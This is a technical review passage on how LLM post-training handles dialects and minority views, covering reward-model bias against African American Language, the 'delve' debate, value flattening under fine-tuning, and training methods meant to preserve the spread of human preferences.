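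### Reward models and African American Language

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), also called African American English. They compared it with White Mainstream English, usually known as standard American English. AAL has its own grammar and pronunciation. For example, speakers often leave out "is", so "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" can become "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

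Software produced most of the paired texts. The researchers started from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, and removed the programming questions, leaving 1,843 prompts. They then converted every prompt and both of its answers into AAL, using ten grammatical rules from a system called VALUE and ten respelling rules from another, PhonATe. In earlier work, AAL speakers had accepted at least 91 percent of the grammatical changes, and had rated the respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. A second set had 2,365 AAL texts, mostly tweets, and people wrote both these and the standard versions.

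All 17 reward models were worse at picking the better answer when the texts were in AAL. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. All 17 scored the standard version of an answer above the AAL version on the software-made pairs, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Even when the prompt was in AAL, every model scored replies in standard English higher.

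The preference disappeared on the texts that people had written. Six reward models scored the standard versions higher, nine scored the AAL versions higher, and two showed no significant preference. Part of the bias on the software-made pairs may therefore be a penalty for unnatural text. The rules sometimes produced non-words such as "uploat", which a reward model could mark down as a spelling mistake. But tweets without a prompt are also unlike what a reward model normally scores, so neither set shows how these models would score an AAL speaker's own answer to a question.

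Later evidence is also mixed. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that reward models gave higher scores to single words used only in AAL than to single words used only in standard English. But they gave lower scores to full pieces of reasoning written in AAL, by amounts that depended on the task and the model.

Yang also compared embeddings and found an average similarity of 0.92 between tweets in AAL and their standard versions, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. Dialect versions made by software scored above 0.98. These scores should be high, since the meaning is the same, but they also show that embedding distance can barely detect the loss of a dialect. ReDiPO, which rewards answers for being unlike the other candidates, would probably treat an AAL answer as a near-duplicate of the standard one and give both a low diversity score.

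A language model that judges preference pairs usually sees both answers at once, which may worsen its bias against dialect. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and politeness. Each pair expressed the same intent in African American Language (AAL) and in standard English. The models rated the AAL tweets more negatively, and the gap widened when they saw both tweets together and widened further when the prompt named the dialects. Fine-tuning a model to give both versions the same scores narrowed some of the gaps when it rated tweets one at a time, but not reliably when it rated them side by side. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show the side-by-side effect. Rating a tweet for intelligence is a different task from choosing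 the more helpful answer, but a judge with this bias would tend to select the AAL answer as the one to train against.

### How models reply to dialect speakers

A judge can only reject an answer in dialect if the model writes one, and models seldom do. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, followed ten open model lineages through their published stages of post-training. They wrote 287 requests in standard American English and rendered each in six other varieties: British, Australian and Appalachian English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore), Nigerian Pidgin and AAL. They then measured how far the replies moved toward the user's variety:

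$$\text{convergence}=\frac{\text{density in replies to dialect requests}-\text{density in replies to standard requests}}{\text{density in dialect requests}-\text{density in standard requests}}$$

Density is how often features of the variety occur in a text, as a share of the places where they could. Phrases copied from the request don't count. Convergence is 1 if the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 if the model answers both users in the same variety.

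For British spelling, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 had a convergence of 0.171 as a base model, 0.120 after SFT, 0.058 after DPO and 0.060 after reinforcement learning. For AAL, convergence was only 0.022 in the base model and close to zero after SFT. The base model therefore had only a slight tendency to reply in AAL, and SFT removed nearly all of it before the model trained on any rejected answers.

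Olmo 2 could still write AAL after DPO. When a prompt asked for a reply in the user's variety, the model used AAL features at 57 percent of their rate in authentic texts, compared with about 1 percent in its ordinary replies. Chatbots also do not always reply in standard English. Five deployed chatbots hardly ever matched AAL, but their convergence for Nigerian Pidgin ranged from 0.116 to 0.502.

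Two models that answer everyone in standard English may still have learned different preferences. To detect this, Kou and colleagues took two replies with the same content, one in dialect (y_d) and one in standard English (y_s), and measured how much a training stage changed the probability of each:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the reply. With x_d and x_s as the dialect and standard versions of the request, the "matching bonus" is

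$$\text{MB}=\big[\hat r(x_d,y_d)-\hat r(x_d,y_s)\big]-\big[\hat r(x_s,y_d)-\hat r(x_s,y_s)\big]$$

The first bracket measures how much the training stage favoured the dialect reply for a dialect speaker. The second measures the same thing for a speaker of standard English, and is subtracted from the first.

For AAL, DPO's matching bonus was negative in nine of the ten lineages. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 it was −0.018 per token, which over a 200-token reply adds up to a factor of about 37 in the odds of a dialect reply, to the disadvantage of the AAL speaker. For British and Australian spelling, the bonus was not detectably negative in nine lineages. After an adjustment for the replies' length and their probability before DPO, the update favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAL and Singlish in all ten lineages.

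Kou and colleagues chose this comparison after registering their plans, and their registered analysis found a clear effect in only two lineages. The comparison is also between spelling and grammar or vocabulary, so the difference may come from the kind of feature rather than the standing of its speakers. SFT showed the same contrast, which is more telling for the question of negatives. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, the contrast was 0.033 per token for SFT and 0.027 for DPO.

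One likely reason is the training data. Fewer than 1 percent of the prompts in the preference data for Olmo 2 and Tülu 3 contained recognizable dialect. Even British English is in the minority. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) searched 21 public post-training datasets for words with distinct American and British forms. Of nearly 29 million occurrences, 76 percent were American, rising to 81 percent in data for preferences, rewards and safety. SFT copies such a skew directly, while the effect of DPO depends more on how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones.

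### Training against a model's own standard replies

Kou and colleagues also tried to reverse the default, in experiments that come close to testing the report's question for dialect. They repeated DPO on the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 and added pairs in which the rejected answer was a standard reply and the chosen answer was the same reply in AAL or Singlish. Adding up to 20,000 such pairs (14 percent of the data) had no detectable effect. Adding 60,000 (a third of the data) raised convergence by 0.043 on average, measured on dialect features absent from the added pairs. But users who wrote in standard English then also got some dialect, and in one run the Singlish replies used the trained features at more than nine times the user's rate.

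A second method, calibrated accommodation pairs, begins with the model's own reply to the standard version of a request. Software renders this reply twice, once with about as much dialect as the user's request and once with dialect in every sentence. Training then uses three kinds of pair:

- For a dialect speaker, the moderate version is preferred to the model's own standard reply.
- For a dialect speaker, the moderate version is preferred to the heavy one.
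- For a speaker of standard English, the model's own reply is preferred to the heavy version.

The table compares several versions of this training with a control that used only standard replies. The last column gives the increase in dialect features per 100 words in replies to speakers of standard English.

| Training | Gain in convergence | Unwanted dialect |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds of pair | 0.173 | 0.00 |
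| Without the moderate-over-heavy pairs | 0.583 | 0.04 |
| Only the moderate-over-standard pairs | 0.201 | 0.38 |
| SFT on the moderate replies | −0.001 | 0.03 |

SFT on the dialect replies had no effect, but training the model to prefer them to its own standard replies raised convergence by 0.201. In this case, training against the model's own answers restored a minority form that imitation alone did not. The SFT result comes from a single run of a very small model, so it needs repeating. The gain also depended on having target answers in dialect, which ordinary training data do not supply.

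The method is still rough. In AAL replies, the trained model used the features it was trained on at only 17 percent of the user's rate, and it still used some dialect when users explicitly asked for standard English. On the larger Qwen3 8B, convergence rose by only 0.017.

Not every speaker wants a chatbot to answer in dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and others in which AAL speakers rated an AAL chatbot as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. An AAL speaker may prefer a reply in standard English, so low convergence is a loss only for users who want a reply in dialect.

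### "Delve" and Nigerian English

A human variety of English may have helped make the word "delve" typical of language models. If so, a penalty on typical wording would also penalise the people who use that variety, rather than favour them.

In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that the word "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. The Nigerian news site TheCable reported that some Nigerians objected, saying they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots existed. That same month, the journalist Alex Hern argued in the *Guardian* that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that African workers who helped train the models had passed the word on to them.

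There is little evidence for this story. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, searched a large collection of online news for "delve into". The phrase occurred about 1.5 to 1.7 times per million words from 2018 to 2022 and 4.7 times in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. It was most frequent in Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not among the top users.

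In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) found "delve" about four times as often in a Nigerian collection as in an American one. But the Nigerian figure rests on five occurrences in about 400,000 words, which is compatible with a true rate from 4 to 29 per million. The two findings can both be right, since Nigerians could use "delve" more than Americans do and less than Malaysians do.

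Chooi also looked for the influence of Nigerian workers on the models. Scale AI, a company that supplies human feedback to AI developers, closed its platform in Nigeria between the releases of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Meta probably used Scale AI's workers, so Nigerians may have helped train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1. Post-training moved Llama 2's word pairs toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1's away from it. Llama 2 also avoided contractions such as "it's", as formal Nigerian English tends to. However, other parts of the training changed between the two releases. And if Nigerian workers were the source of "delve", Llama 2 should have used it more than Llama 3.1, but the word occurred 7 times in Llama 2's output and 12 times in a slightly larger sample from Llama 3.1.

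Human feedback may still have made such words common, whoever the raters were. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, identified words that a post-trained Llama model used far more than its base model, such as "nuanced" and "underscore". They then showed people pairs of scientific abstracts in which one version had more of these words than the other. About 90 percent of the 400 participants came from Africa. In the 4,039 ratings that passed quality checks, participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time.

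Under the usual logistic model of preferences, 52.4 percent corresponds to a reward gap of

$$\log\frac{0.524}{0.476}\approx 0.096$$

Even a gap this small can make the favoured wording dominate if the KL penalty is weak. The researchers left out "delve" and 20 other words already notorious as signs of AI, because people had begun to react against them. Their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), found signs that raters treat "delve" differently from other overused words.

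A penalty on "delve", such as Antislop's, would affect Nigerian usage in a way that depends on the human baseline. In Chooi's counts, Llama 3.1 used "delve" about 49 times per million words, Nigerian writers about 12 times, and American speakers and writers about 3 times. The model therefore overuses the word, at about 16 times the American rate and 4 times the Nigerian rate. Training it down to the American rate would make it use the word a quarter as often as the Nigerian writers did, and an outright ban would remove a word that is ordinary in several varieties of English.

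The "delve" case shows that wording typical of a model can also be typical of a human minority, so a penalty on typical wording may also reduce minority usage. But none of these sources reports a test of a model trained to avoid "delve", and losing one verb would do little to suppress a variety of English. The greater harm is arguably that human writers are suspected of using AI. Chooi warns that AI-text detectors could wrongly flag people whose English resembles that of the workers who trained the models.

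### Flattened values without negatives

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, provide evidence that a model's answers about values can become more uniform without any training against negative examples. They fine-tuned six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on responses to the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes, from 20 people in each of 14 countries. They used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so every example was a target answer.

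To test the models, the researchers described 80 other respondents per country by age, sex, region, education, social class and marital status. They asked the model to answer 31 survey questions as each person would. The similarity of two answers a and b to a question with k options is

$$s(a,b)=\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{|a-b|}{k-1}&\text{if the options form a scale}\\[6pt] 1 \text{ if } a=b,\ \text{otherwise } 0&\text{if they do not}\end{cases}$$

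Alignment is the average similarity, s, between the model's answer and the real person's. Diversity is the average of 1 − s across pairs of answers the model gives when answering as people from different countries. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

Fine-tuning raised alignment in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity scores started between 17.5 and 31.2 and fell below 11, while the real respondents scored 37.9. Before fine-tuning, the models chose the most popular answer to a question 39 to 42 percent of the time, and afterwards they usually chose it about half the time or more. Leaving the United States and Australia out of the training data made little difference to this pattern.

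The alignment score itself rewards some of this flattening, because a model that never gives a minority answer can score higher than one that reproduces the population's answers. Suppose 60 percent of people answer A, 25 percent B, 10 percent C and 5 percent D, and nothing in a person's description helps to predict their answer. A model that always answers A matches the real person in 60 percent of cases, while one that gives all four answers at the human rates matches in only 43.5 percent.

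The test also misses minority answers that a model would sometimes give, because Zhang, Xu and Zhang always took the most likely answer instead of sampling. A model that had learned the shares of 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent perfectly would have answered A every time. The drop in diversity is still real, since the same procedure gave more varied answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, a model's top answer depended less on whom it was imitating, but the test doesn't show whether the other answers became less likely.

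One result suggests that the fine-tuned models also failed to learn how often people give each answer. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54 percent of human respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang, Xu and Zhang suggest that the models defaulted to a middle option that lies close to most human answers. That would raise the alignment score, but SFT gives no partial credit for near misses, so it would not favour an option for being close. If the training data resembled the test data on this question, a model that had learned the human frequencies would have chosen the majority answer.

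Fine-tuning had a less uniform effect on the Nigerian respondents whom the models matched least well than the paper's summary suggests. Training on all 14 countries improved alignment with this group for three of the six models, but lowered it from 51.5 to 37.6 for Qwen2.5 and from 50.4 to 42.5 for Llama 3.1. All six models got worse when the training data left out the United States and Australia, which is hard to explain if the dominance of Western data causes the poor alignment.

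SFT alone produced these results, so flattened values in a finished assistant are not evidence that training against rejected answers flattened them. The study also can't rule out that effect, because it included no training with rejected answers for comparison.

### Answers that never reach the judge

Even a judge with a strong preference for minority values can't select an answer that isn't among the candidates. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often this happens. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose among four answers. Three were prepared to represent two opposing values and a balance between them, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer.

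Most of the requests concerned two dimensions that researchers use to summarize the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. In every country, people's choices spread widely over both dimensions. Almost all the English answers from 21 language models fell in the secular and self-expressive region, which contained only 41 percent of the people.

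Some of the human spread is probably noise, because each person's position is based on a third as many requests as each model's. But chance can't explain why all 21 models lean the same way. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional and survival values.

Preference datasets usually offer a rater at most four candidate answers. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15 percent of cases and survival values in 30 percent, averaged across models. If the rate were the same for every request, 15 percent would mean that about 4 percent of individual answers expressed traditional values. Raising the sampling temperature did not reliably help, since more random wording does not necessarily change the values expressed.

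Suppose 30 percent of raters would prefer a traditional answer, but only 15 percent of comparisons include one. Those raters could then choose a traditional answer in at most 4.5 percent of all comparisons. When a comparison doesn't include one, they have to pick the secular answer they dislike least, and the dataset records that as their preference.

Training can't directly correct the omission. SFT on chosen answers can't include an answer that wasn't offered. DPO's loss contains only the two answers in each pair, and reinforcement learning rewards only answers that the model samples. Training can still change a missing answer's probability, but only as a side effect. A reward model might learn from other prompts that many people value religious comfort, but training can't reinforce such an answer until the language model writes one.

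To get more varied candidates, Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked a single model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Traditional values then appeared among the four answers in 60 percent of cases and survival values in 53 percent, even though the instruction named neither. As with verbalized sampling, the model could express the rarer values but seldom did so unless asked for diversity.

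They then tested whether this made minority values learnable. A judge model chose the candidate answer closest to a given value, such as traditional values, and two Llama models trained on its choices with SFT, DPO or GRPO. The prompts came from PRISM. With ordinary candidates, whether from one model or from 21, the trained models beat the originals on the intended value about half the time, as expected by chance. With negatively correlated candidates from one model, they won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. The same judge picked the answers and scored the results, but it did so in every condition, so its errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

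The ordinary candidates for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model were its own samples, so the answers DPO trained it to avoid were also its own. This training did not bring out traditional answers, even with a judge that favoured tradition, because the chosen answers were nearly as secular as the rejected ones. This is a strong objection to the idea that penalising a model's typical answers is enough to bring out minority views. The same loss did teach traditional values when the candidates were better, so DPO's use of negatives did not cause the failure.

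This explanation fits GRPO less well. In every condition, GRPO trained on fresh samples from the model, and the dataset supplied only the answers that the judge compared them with. Negatively correlated candidates therefore can't have helped by adding missing answers to the samples, but they may have made the judge's comparisons more informative.

The researchers used their sampling method to build *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where raters disagree. But if developers average those judgments into a single reward, the majority's preferred answer will still score highest, even when the minority's is among the candidates.

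## Training methods that try to keep the spread of human answers

Training can produce a model that almost never gives the minority's answer, even when the candidates include every viewpoint and the dataset records how raters split. Several research groups have tried to make the model's answers reproduce that split. Most aim for distributional pluralism, in which a model expresses each view in proportion to how common it is in a population.

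### How a 60 to 40 split becomes 98 to 2

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual logistic model of preferences turns a 60 percent preference for A over D into a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Putting this into the formula for the best outcome under a KL penalty gives

$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(D)}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(A)}{p_{\text{ref}}(D)}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

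Suppose the reference model gives the two answers equally often. With β at 1, the trained model reproduces the 60 to 40 split. With β at 0.1, the ratio of 1.5 is raised to the tenth power, to about 58, so A gets 98.3 percent and D 1.7 percent. With β at 0.01, D practically never appears. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that with no penalty, even a 51 to 49 split makes the model always give the majority's answer.

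Xiao and colleagues call the near-total loss of a minority preference "preference collapse" and attribute it mainly to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives A 99 times as often as D, while 60 percent of raters prefer D. After training with β at 1, the model still gives D only 1.5 percent of the time. They drew two answers per prompt and found that a reference model based on Llama 2 7B often gave one a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because the probability of a text shrinks with every added token. Two long essays for the same position can therefore differ enormously in probability, so the finding doesn't show a similar imbalance between positions.

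### A regularizer that matches preference shares

To find a penalty that leaves the raters' split intact, Xiao and colleagues begin with an unknown function R of an answer's probability. For one prompt with k possible answers, training maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\big(r_i+R(p_i)\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i=1$$

With a multiplier μ for the condition, the derivative with respect to each probability must be zero at the maximum:

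$$r_i+R(p_i)+p_iR'(p_i)+\mu=0$$

The desired result is that each answer's probability is e raised to its reward, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all answers. This means that each reward equals log p_i plus a constant. Substituting it gives

$$R(p)+p\,R'(p)=-\log p+c$$

The left side is the derivative of p times R(p), so integrating both sides and dividing by p yields

$$R(p)=-\log p+C_1+\frac{C_2}{p}$$

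Of these terms, only −log p affects training. C₁ adds the same amount whatever the model answers, and the last term, averaged over the answers, is always k times C₂. The average of −log p is the entropy of the model's answers, so preference matching means maximizing reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy and no reference model.

In the 60 to 40 case, the rewards can be set to log 0.6 and log 0.4. If a is A's share, training maximizes

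$$a\log 0.6+(1-a)\log 0.4-a\log a-(1-a)\log(1-a)$$

The derivative is log(0.6/0.4) − log(a/(1−a)), which is zero when a is 0.6.

However, the formula matches preference shares between individual texts, and a position can be expressed in many texts. Suppose A can be worded in ten acceptable ways and D in only one, and raters prefer each version of A to D by 60 to 40. Each version of A is then 1.5 times as likely as D, and the ten versions together get 94 percent of the probability.

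The same counting problem also makes nonsense more likely. Almost all possible token sequences are meaningless, and each gets a small share of the probability unless the reward model scores it extremely low. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT 1.3B, a small model from Meta, with the plain entropy term, it stopped writing natural text. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is effectively choosing among at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF.

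Their remedy applies the entropy term only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold and uses an ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. They prove that the optimum matches the reward model's shares among the answers above the threshold. But the experiments used thresholds of 0.1 to 0.5, and a whole paragraph never has a probability that high, so they presumably applied the thresholds token by token. The theorem covers only whole answers.

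To test this version, Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers per prompt and used KL divergence to measure how far the model's relative probabilities for them were from the reward model's preference. The best settings reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. But in the same OPT run, the entropy of the output fell from 1.85 to 1.71, so the output became less varied even though the method was derived from an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold steers the model towards answers that were already likely. These results show closer agreement with a reward model, but not that minority answers became more common.

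### Separating the two parts of the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but reduce its influence. They start from the fact that the KL penalty is the difference between two quantities:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\log p_{\text{ref}}(y)}_{\text{cross-entropy}}-\underbrace{\Big(-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)\Big)}_{\text{entropy}}$$

The cross-entropy is high when the model gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely, and the entropy is high when the answers are spread out. Ordinary training multiplies both by β, so a developer who lowers β to let the model learn more from raters also weakens the pressure to stay varied. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives the entropy its own weight, α. For two answers, the optimum becomes

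$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(D)}=\left(\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(A)}{p_{\text{ref}}(D)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

A larger α reduces both the effect of the reference model's preference and the amplification of the majority. The table shows D's share when 40 percent of raters prefer D to A. It first covers a reference model that gives both answers equally often, then one that gives A 12 times as often as D, as in the running example.

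| Setting | Even start | A starts 12 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF or DPO, α = β = 0.1 | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| SPL, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 11.6% | 3.7% |
| SPL, α = 0.4, β = 0.1 | 26.6% | 16.3% |
| SPL, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 40.0% | 34.2% |
| Preference matching | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The method also has a version that trains directly on preference pairs. Its loss is the DPO loss with α in front of the current model's log ratio and β in front of the reference model's:

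$$L_{\text{SPL}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

For a fixed β, the optimum is DPO's optimum with every answer's probability raised to the power β/α and rescaled. This resembles sampling at a higher temperature, except that it flattens the distribution over whole answers rather than each next-token choice. When every token choice is flattened, small chances of a nonsensical token add up over a long text.

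Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data and compared SPL with DPO at various temperatures. They paired three measures of quality with three of diversity. In all nine pairings, SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature scaling. DPO did at least as well as SPL in three of the nine when it used sampling methods that exclude the least likely tokens.

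One of their tests measured stances directly. Models wrote 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online questionnaire, and GPT-4o mini rated each response from strong disagreement to strong agreement. SPL with α at twice β produced more varied ratings than DPO. Raising DPO's temperature to 1.4 made its ratings about as varied as SPL's, but its text was much less coherent. This is some of the better evidence that changing the loss can widen the range of positions a model takes. But the researchers didn't compare the spread of ratings with the spread of answers in any human population. Also, in a sample response about class and nationality, the SPL model supported its stance with a garbled quotation attributed to Frantz Fanon.

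On hard school mathematics problems, 128 attempts produced at least one correct answer 58 percent of the time with SPL at an α/β of 1.1, compared with 49 percent with DPO. But the added variety came with lower first-attempt accuracy on easy problems, at 24 percent with SPL compared with 34 percent with DPO.

Full proportionality also seems to reduce quality too much in practice, since SPL worked best somewhere between DPO and an α of 1. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noisy ratings are one reason. Raters in HH-RLHF disagree on about 37 percent of pairs, and much of this disagreement may come from carelessness or indifference. Ordinary training suppresses such noise much as a majority vote would, but a method that preserves every split among raters also keeps the noise.

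### Learning from many people's answers

A developer can avoid the problem of amplified preferences by training on people's answers instead of their ratings. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, do this with supervised fine-tuning, so their method has no negatives. (Sorensen also led the earlier roadmap that distinguished the three kinds of pluralism.)

One method trains the model on a collection of more than 90 tasks in which varied answers are normal, such as individuals' survey responses, poems in a given form and draws from random distributions. Each training example contains a description of the task followed by many answers in random order, and the loss is computed only on the answers. The model has to predict the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by giving each plausible answer a probability that matches how often it occurs. As it sees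 more answers, it can adjust its predictions to the particular person or source. The model sees the data only once, which discourages it from memorizing individual answers.

Sorensen and colleagues tested three model families on seven datasets that they had kept out of training. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance in the roadmap study, where 0 is a perfect match. These are the results for questions from international opinion surveys:

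| Model | Base model | Assistant | After Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |

Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in ten of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, tied in ten and lost in one. The standard assistants were further from the target distribution than the base models on every dataset.

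Spectrum Tuning also led models to give more distinct valid answers. For 22 tasks with many valid answers, the researchers drew 100 outputs per model, using only a description as the prompt, and counted the distinct valid ones. The average was 36.7 after Spectrum Tuning, 11.7 for the assistants, which repeated answers, and 5.8 for the base models, which often failed to do the task.

Further experiments suggest that the training data matter more than the format. Training only on the first answer in each example matched the target distributions just as well. Starting from the assistant instead of the base model also worked as well, with an average divergence of 0.069 in both cases, down from 0.228 for the assistants. As with the Olmo 3 Instruct model, supervised training on broader data undid much of the narrowing from earlier post-training.

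However, the resulting models are worse assistants. On tests of general ability, they scored about the same as base models and below the standard assistants. They also often ignored instructions such as a five-word limit. Sorensen and colleagues think that giving the best single reply and covering the range of replies may conflict so deeply that developers will need a separate model for each.

### An ensemble of reward functions

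A developer can train several models that disagree with one another, instead of making one model reproduce the disagreement. The method in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) does not require sorting raters into groups. It needs only the share of raters who preferred each answer. This helps because people in the same demographic group often have different views, and many datasets don't record who gave each rating.

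One method learns a set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For a single question where people split 60 to 40 between two answers, two functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are enough. The method then trains a separate language model on each function. A service could show the user an answer from every model, choose the model that fits the user, or pick a model at random according to the weights. With random choice, the service can reproduce the 60 to 40 split even if each model always gives its highest-scoring answer.

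Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even for one prompt with known preference shares. But Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can come close. A simple version of the argument starts by drawing k people at random and using one reward function for each, weighted equally. If a share p of the population prefers an answer, the share in the sample has variance p(1−p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 functions must therefore have an average squared error of 0.01 or less, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points.

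That guarantee is too loose to protect small minorities. Leaving out a view held by 5 percent of people adds at most 0.05 squared, or 0.0025, to the squared error on any pair. A set could therefore meet the 0.01 standard without representing any view held by fewer than a tenth of the population. A random draw of 25 people would completely miss a 5 percent minority 28 percent of the time.

Halpern and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that a calibrated set might include an extreme or harmful viewpoint. They prove that developers can remove reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often while keeping the error within a limit. That limit can be large for contested questions. If even the best single function disagrees with a random person in a quarter of comparisons, the theorem allows removals only when the error limit is above 33 percentage points. The criterion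 also measures unpopularity rather than harm, so it would exclude a small community that disagrees with the majority on most questions even if its views are harmless. In their experiments, the learned sets predicted the raters' splits better than the best possible single reward function, which can only assign each pair entirely to one side. This result concerns reward functions, so it doesn't show how varied the trained models' answers would be.

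### Estimating first choices from pairs

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to train a model to give each answer in proportion to the number of people who like it best, a goal they call population-proportional alignment. Their method needs no group labels and produces a single model.

Pairwise comparisons put a ceiling on how many people can rank an answer first. If 75 percent of people prefer A to D, at most 25 percent can have D as their favourite. An answer's ceiling, u, is therefore its share in its worst comparison, and Kim and colleagues set the probabilities in proportion to the ceilings:

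$$p(y_i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j},\qquad u_i=\min_{j\neq i}P(y_i\succ y_j)$$

With only two answers, this reproduces the split exactly. Suppose instead that there are four answers, A, B, C and D, which are the favourites of 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent of people, and that everyone ranks the remaining answers alphabetically. A does worst against B, which it beats by 75 to 25, so its ceiling is 75 percent. The ceilings for B, C and D are 25, 10 and 5 percent. Dividing each ceiling by the sum of all four gives shares of about 65, 22, 9 and 4 percent, so D keeps 87 percent of its proportional share. The paper proves that, in general, every answer receives at least its proportional share divided by the sum of the ceilings.

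Exact proportionality is impossible with this kind of data, because different populations can produce identical comparisons. If half of a population ranks A first, C second and B last, and the other half ranks B first, C second and A last, every comparison is a tie. The method then gives each answer a third of the probability, so C, a compromise that nobody ranks first, takes probability from the answers people favour.

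Kim and colleagues also prove that the goal conflicts with a standard principle of voting theory, that if a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, that answer should always win. Their method includes a setting that gradually shifts the model from proportional shares to that winner.

On rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, the most proportional setting gave every film at least 49 percent of its proportional share. RLHF gave some films no share, but its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film in 78 percent of comparisons, compared with 60 percent for the proportional method. The results for language models were weaker. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered questions about favourite colours after training on preferences from 1,000 simulated people. Every colour received at least 9 percent of its proportional share, whereas the lowest share after DPO was almost zero. The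 lowest share rose from 38 to 50 percent for answers that differed in style, and from 13 to 14 percent for answers that differed in level of expertise. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons for style and expertise, so they don't show how the method would handle real disagreements between people.

### Training on survey percentages

The most direct method is to use survey percentages as the training target. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) did this with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 assistant. It used the SFT loss but replaced the frequencies in a dataset with the survey percentages, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those percentages.

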